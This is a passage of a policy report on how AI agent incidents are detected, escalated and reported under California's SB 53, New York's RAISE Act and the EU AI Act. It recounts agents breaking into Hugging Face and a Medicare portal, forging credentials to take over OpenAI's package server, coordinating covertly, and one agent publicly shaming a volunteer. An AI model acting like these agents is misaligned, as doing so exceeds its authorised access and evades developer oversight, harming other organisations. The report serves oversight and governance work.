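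Volunteers can choose their own questions and publish without asking the developer, but they usually see only what the agents wrote in public. They can count messages but cannot read the reasoning behind them, rerun the model or be sure whose model it is. They are likely to make mistakes by accepting forgeries, counting duplicates or attributing messages to the wrong source. Investigators inside a company are more likely to go wrong by trusting an incomplete dataset or an AI analyst. Because they tend to make different mistakes, the two groups are good checks on each other.

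Comparing their findings could even give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose a developer's private list has 80 incidents and outsiders independently find 20, of which 10 are on the list. Half of the outsiders' own finds were already on the developer's list, which suggests that the list covers about half of all incidents:

80 × 20 ÷ 10 = 160

The two lists together contain 90 different incidents, so about 70 would remain unknown to both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. In practice, conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both, which makes the estimate too low. The developer would also have to let someone compare the lists.

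Some incidents have almost no chance of appearing in either the developer's records or public sources. An agent may run on a customer's private machines, where the developer keeps no full record and the public sees nothing. The haulage firm's stray server is one example, though it could have become public if the clerk who found the $60 charge had posted a screenshot of it.

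## Escalation and reporting: who must tell whom, and how fast

Someone who notices an incident may not pass the information on. Escalation means passing an alert to someone with more authority to act on it. An alert can go from an on-call engineer to the company's leaders, then to the owner of any system an agent has entered, the compute provider, a regulator and other governments. Companies write the rules for the first step and laws cover some reporting to regulators, but the rest depends largely on goodwill.

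### Inside the company

OpenAI has not published the criterion its on-call staff used on 27 June when they let the run continue, or said how long they took to decide. The staff's description of the message board did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response before hacking tests resumed.

In August OpenAI set time goals for these steps. When a monitor flags worrying activity, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. Once alerted, teams have another 30 minutes in which they must either show that the alert is false or pause the activity.

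In August the software raised the alert, but people had to pause the run. CyberScoop's summary, that unresolved issues automatically pause the work, overstates the automation.

If OpenAI meets both goals, a suspicious run should stop within about an hour of the alert. California's complaint alleges that the training run of 20 September continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem. If that is true, OpenAI broke its new rule less than a month after publishing it.

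The rule might not have stopped the June run either. The port sweep was real, but responders had traced it to an authorised hacking test, so they might have called the alert a false positive and carried on. OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers would help more. It includes attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security. The responders had seen agents coordinating through the package server, so the list would have required them to escalate even if they thought the test was going normally.

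OpenAI plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, advises management, and a board committee oversees safety and security. The published plan sets no deadline for telling the advisory group or the board committee about an incident.

### Telling the people affected

On 5 July OpenAI found that somebody had taken over its package server. The next day it reported the software flaw to JFrog, which makes the server. Security teams have reported flaws this way for decades, and most software companies know how to handle such reports. AI developers have no similar custom for warning others that their own agents have begun looking for flaws.

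OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on 20 July, the day it made the connection. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team documented the break-in at least 29 days before the company emailed Services Australia.

California's and New York's AI safety laws send incident reports to public authorities, but neither sets a deadline for telling the organisation whose systems an agent has entered, even if that organisation is a compute provider. Privacy and cybersecurity laws may require a warning in some cases, such as when an intruder takes personal data, but an agent can do a lot on someone else's server without accessing personal data.

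### What the law counts as reportable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers whose models exceed its training-compute threshold to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
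- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour.

The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It does not define "loss of control". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the four-part definition almost word for word. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

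The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm it causes. Its code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these deadlines with American and Chinese rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
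|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| When a loss of control is reportable | If it causes death or bodily injury, results in a catastrophe, or involves deceiving the developer as described above | Same | If it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
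| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | No separate rule |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
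| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion of annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The American penalties are small by comparison. They apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers that train a large enough model must also report incidents.

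New York's reporting period is shorter than California's and can start earlier. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is slow to decide what it has found gets longer to report it. New York gives 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

Members of the public can also file reports in both states. Hugging Face could have filed one, and so could the volunteers who found the messages on the German wiki. The state offices must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

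### Would the 2026 cases have counted?

The July break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident does not meet any of the first three parts of California's definition.

The fourth part is arguable. On 26 June, agents used forged credentials to gain control of OpenAI's package server, which looks like deception to bypass the developer's controls. They were taking a test at the time, but its designers were testing whether agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that fooling a server is different from deceiving the company, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The law contains no method for measuring such an increase.

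Pho (2026) argues that California's first AI safety law did not cover the first rogue AI hacks. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both this law and the vetoed Senate Bill 1047, called the law's narrower approach a mistake.

The Medicare case is clearer. The agent broke into a government portal, but OpenAI has reported no injury, catastrophic damage or attempt to deceive the company. On these facts, neither state law would require a report. New York's law was not yet in force when either incident happened, but applying its definition would have led to the same conclusions.

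The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the July breach. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so an EU regulator might have had jurisdiction over a small part of the incident. It would still have had to decide whether exposing credentials and some internal data counted as serious harm. The code's five-day deadline suggests that its drafters expected serious cyber breaches to be reported. The Medicare portal was outside the EU, and the harm was probably too slight to qualify anyway.

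The table shows what the deadlines would have achieved under broader definitions that required developers to report any unauthorised entry by an agent into a computer system, including the developer's own. It applies each deadline to the dates on which OpenAI's staff learned something important.

| What OpenAI knew | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents were using the package server to move through its network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July | Let the run continue |
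| 5 July: somebody had administrator control of the server | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July | Told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July |
| 20 July: its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | Told Hugging Face that day and the public the next |
| 12 August at the latest: an agent had broken into the Medicare portal | 15 August | 17 August | 27 August | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

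Counting from 20 July, OpenAI reported before all three deadlines, though it had no legal duty to report. A faster deadline would have made no difference, because the delay came before anyone at OpenAI understood what had happened. A reporting law can help with that delay only if it covers the earlier events. Counting from 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have produced a report 11 days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and a 15-day deadline would have produced one a day after they got in.

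An early report might not have prevented the attack, since someone in the state office would have had to understand why notes on a package server mattered. But filing one would have required OpenAI's staff to write down what they had seen, and someone senior would probably have read the report before it went to the government.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53 by requiring monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass other organisations' security (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would address the main gap in July's monitoring, but would not by itself oblige anyone to report the results.

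California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries might reveal problems before they become reportable incidents. For example, a developer that took its June alerts seriously could have mentioned them in its summary. New York will require similar summaries.

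### Near misses

OpenAI's agents caused a near miss when they replaced a program in the package server's store with a doctored copy. Other tests could have loaded and run the copy, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The failed break-in attempt of 8 May was also a near miss.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports as of April 2026. The US guidance from October covers near misses but is voluntary. Other industries go further. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as data for managing risk.

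American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to be honest.

AI developers would be harder to protect in this way. There are thousands of pilots but only a few companies with the most capable models, so removing OpenAI's name from a report about 1,200 agents would not hide the company's identity for long. A developer may also learn of a near miss only by searching old records, whereas a pilot who narrowly avoids another aircraft usually knows it. Still, an early account of the May message board would have helped other developers even if they could guess where it came from.

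### Noise, lawyers and late disclosure

The argument against broad reporting duties is that regulators would receive far more reports than they could read. Anthropic found about 43 serious cases per million runs in its hacking tests. At that rate, a developer with a million runs a day would file about 15,500 reports a year. Ordinary work would produce fewer serious cases, but a law that also required a report whenever an agent ignored an instruction would add many trivial ones.

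A narrower duty could cover cases where an agent enters another organisation's system without permission, takes administrator control of a shared internal system, or hides its actions from the developer. An engineer can usually recognise these without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The number of reports would also be manageable. Even if the 80 or so OpenAI incidents mentioned in California's complaint all happened in one year, a regulator would receive only one or two reports a week.

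Combining related incidents could also reduce noise. Gomez and colleagues note that EU rules require financial companies to combine incidents with the same root cause when deciding whether to report. OpenAI could have treated the message board in May, the server takeover in June and the break-in in July as one continuing incident and updated a single report.

Legal caution is harder to deal with. A company that expects a lawsuit will have lawyers check every sentence, and may put off deciding that an incident happened. During the July response, OpenAI hired outside experts to assist its lawyers, which is common after a security breach and can help keep the experts' findings confidential. In August the company conceded that it could have responded sooner to early signals, and in November it faced a lawsuit over them. Other developers may conclude that being candid increases their legal risk.

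Zhang and colleagues note that under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. This should reassure developers worried about trade secrets, but not those worried about penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California's attorney general may share the reports with the governor, legislators, federal officials and other state agencies. The attorney general also enforces the law. New York's office must consider passing its reports to that state's attorney general, who can also seek penalties. Aviation separates the people who collect reports from those who punish violations, which seems better for learning about mistakes.

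Leaving disclosure to companies has not worked well either, as the Medicare case shows. Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry": developers can see most warning signs before harm occurs but have the least incentive to report them. US banks were also reluctant to report until regulators enforced their reporting rules.

The best compromise is probably for developers to send a short notice within 72 hours, triggered by what the agent did rather than by the harm it caused, and a fuller report later. Both state laws already let developers amend a report as they learn more. Developers could then send the first notice before knowing whether the cause was a misaligned model or a badly configured server. Legislators could also bar the use of a prompt and honest notice as evidence against the company, while allowing penalties for the underlying conduct and for failing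 to report.

### When an employee goes outside the chain

If managers don't escalate, an employee may be the only person who can. Senate Bill 53 forbids developers to silence or retaliate against certain employees who contact the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns raised in good faith. An employee who wins a lawsuit over a violation can recover legal fees.

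These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. OpenAI's incident responders would probably qualify, but a researcher on another team who noticed the message board in May might not.

Even a covered employee would have struggled on 27 June to argue that notes on a server posed a substantial danger to public safety. The stronger argument might have been that the company was breaking its own safety framework, which the law requires large developers to follow. An employee who sees that nobody is doing the monitoring the framework promises can report that without predicting a catastrophe.

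The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on more general laws. The EU AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Other governments

An agent can cross a border in seconds, as the Medicare case showed, but governments have no agreed test for when one should tell another about an incident. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for sorting incidents into three groups. *Escalate* means governments need to coordinate, *alert* means they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means no international response is necessary.

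An assessor first checks that AI contributed to the incident and that the incident is within scope. The assessor escalates immediately, even without confirmed harm, if the incident involves AI help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights, or a developer's loss of control. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report a single case of smallpox. For other incidents, the assessor looks for related cases, then considers how severe and reversible the harm is and whether it has spread across borders. A near miss that reveals a wider weakness leads to an alert.

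The team tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no response. The only loss-of-control case, in which a coding agent publicly shamed a volunteer who had rejected its work, led to an alert. The criteria worked better on sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause than on harm that accumulates from many small events. The team chose the cases and applied the criteria itself, and acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently.

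The Medicare case would probably lead to an alert, because it crossed a border but did little harm. The July break-in calls for immediate escalation if "loss of developer control" means that agents acted outside OpenAI's limits for days, but an alert would be enough if it means that OpenAI could no longer stop them.

Senior officials had similar trouble in a simulated crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK's AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an open-weight model with similar abilities and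 few safeguards appeared, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

In exercises about criminal misuse of AI, officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries, and found international negotiations too slow to help. The exercises do not show how officials would handle AI agents acting on their own, which would probably be harder because there would be no criminals to arrest and the developer itself might not know what its agents were doing.

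The officials wanted thresholds and information-sharing arrangements in place before a crisis. They suggested using public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. New York's law requires large developers to give the state three named contacts for official enquiries.

According to Zhang and colleagues, China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. These guidelines are meant for companies that provide AI services. Most of China's current rules deal with harmful content and security rather than catastrophic risk.

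In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but only if the government whose company runs the agent knows about the escape. Neither California's law nor New York's would require a developer to tell any American official if its agent broke into a foreign health portal without hurting anyone.
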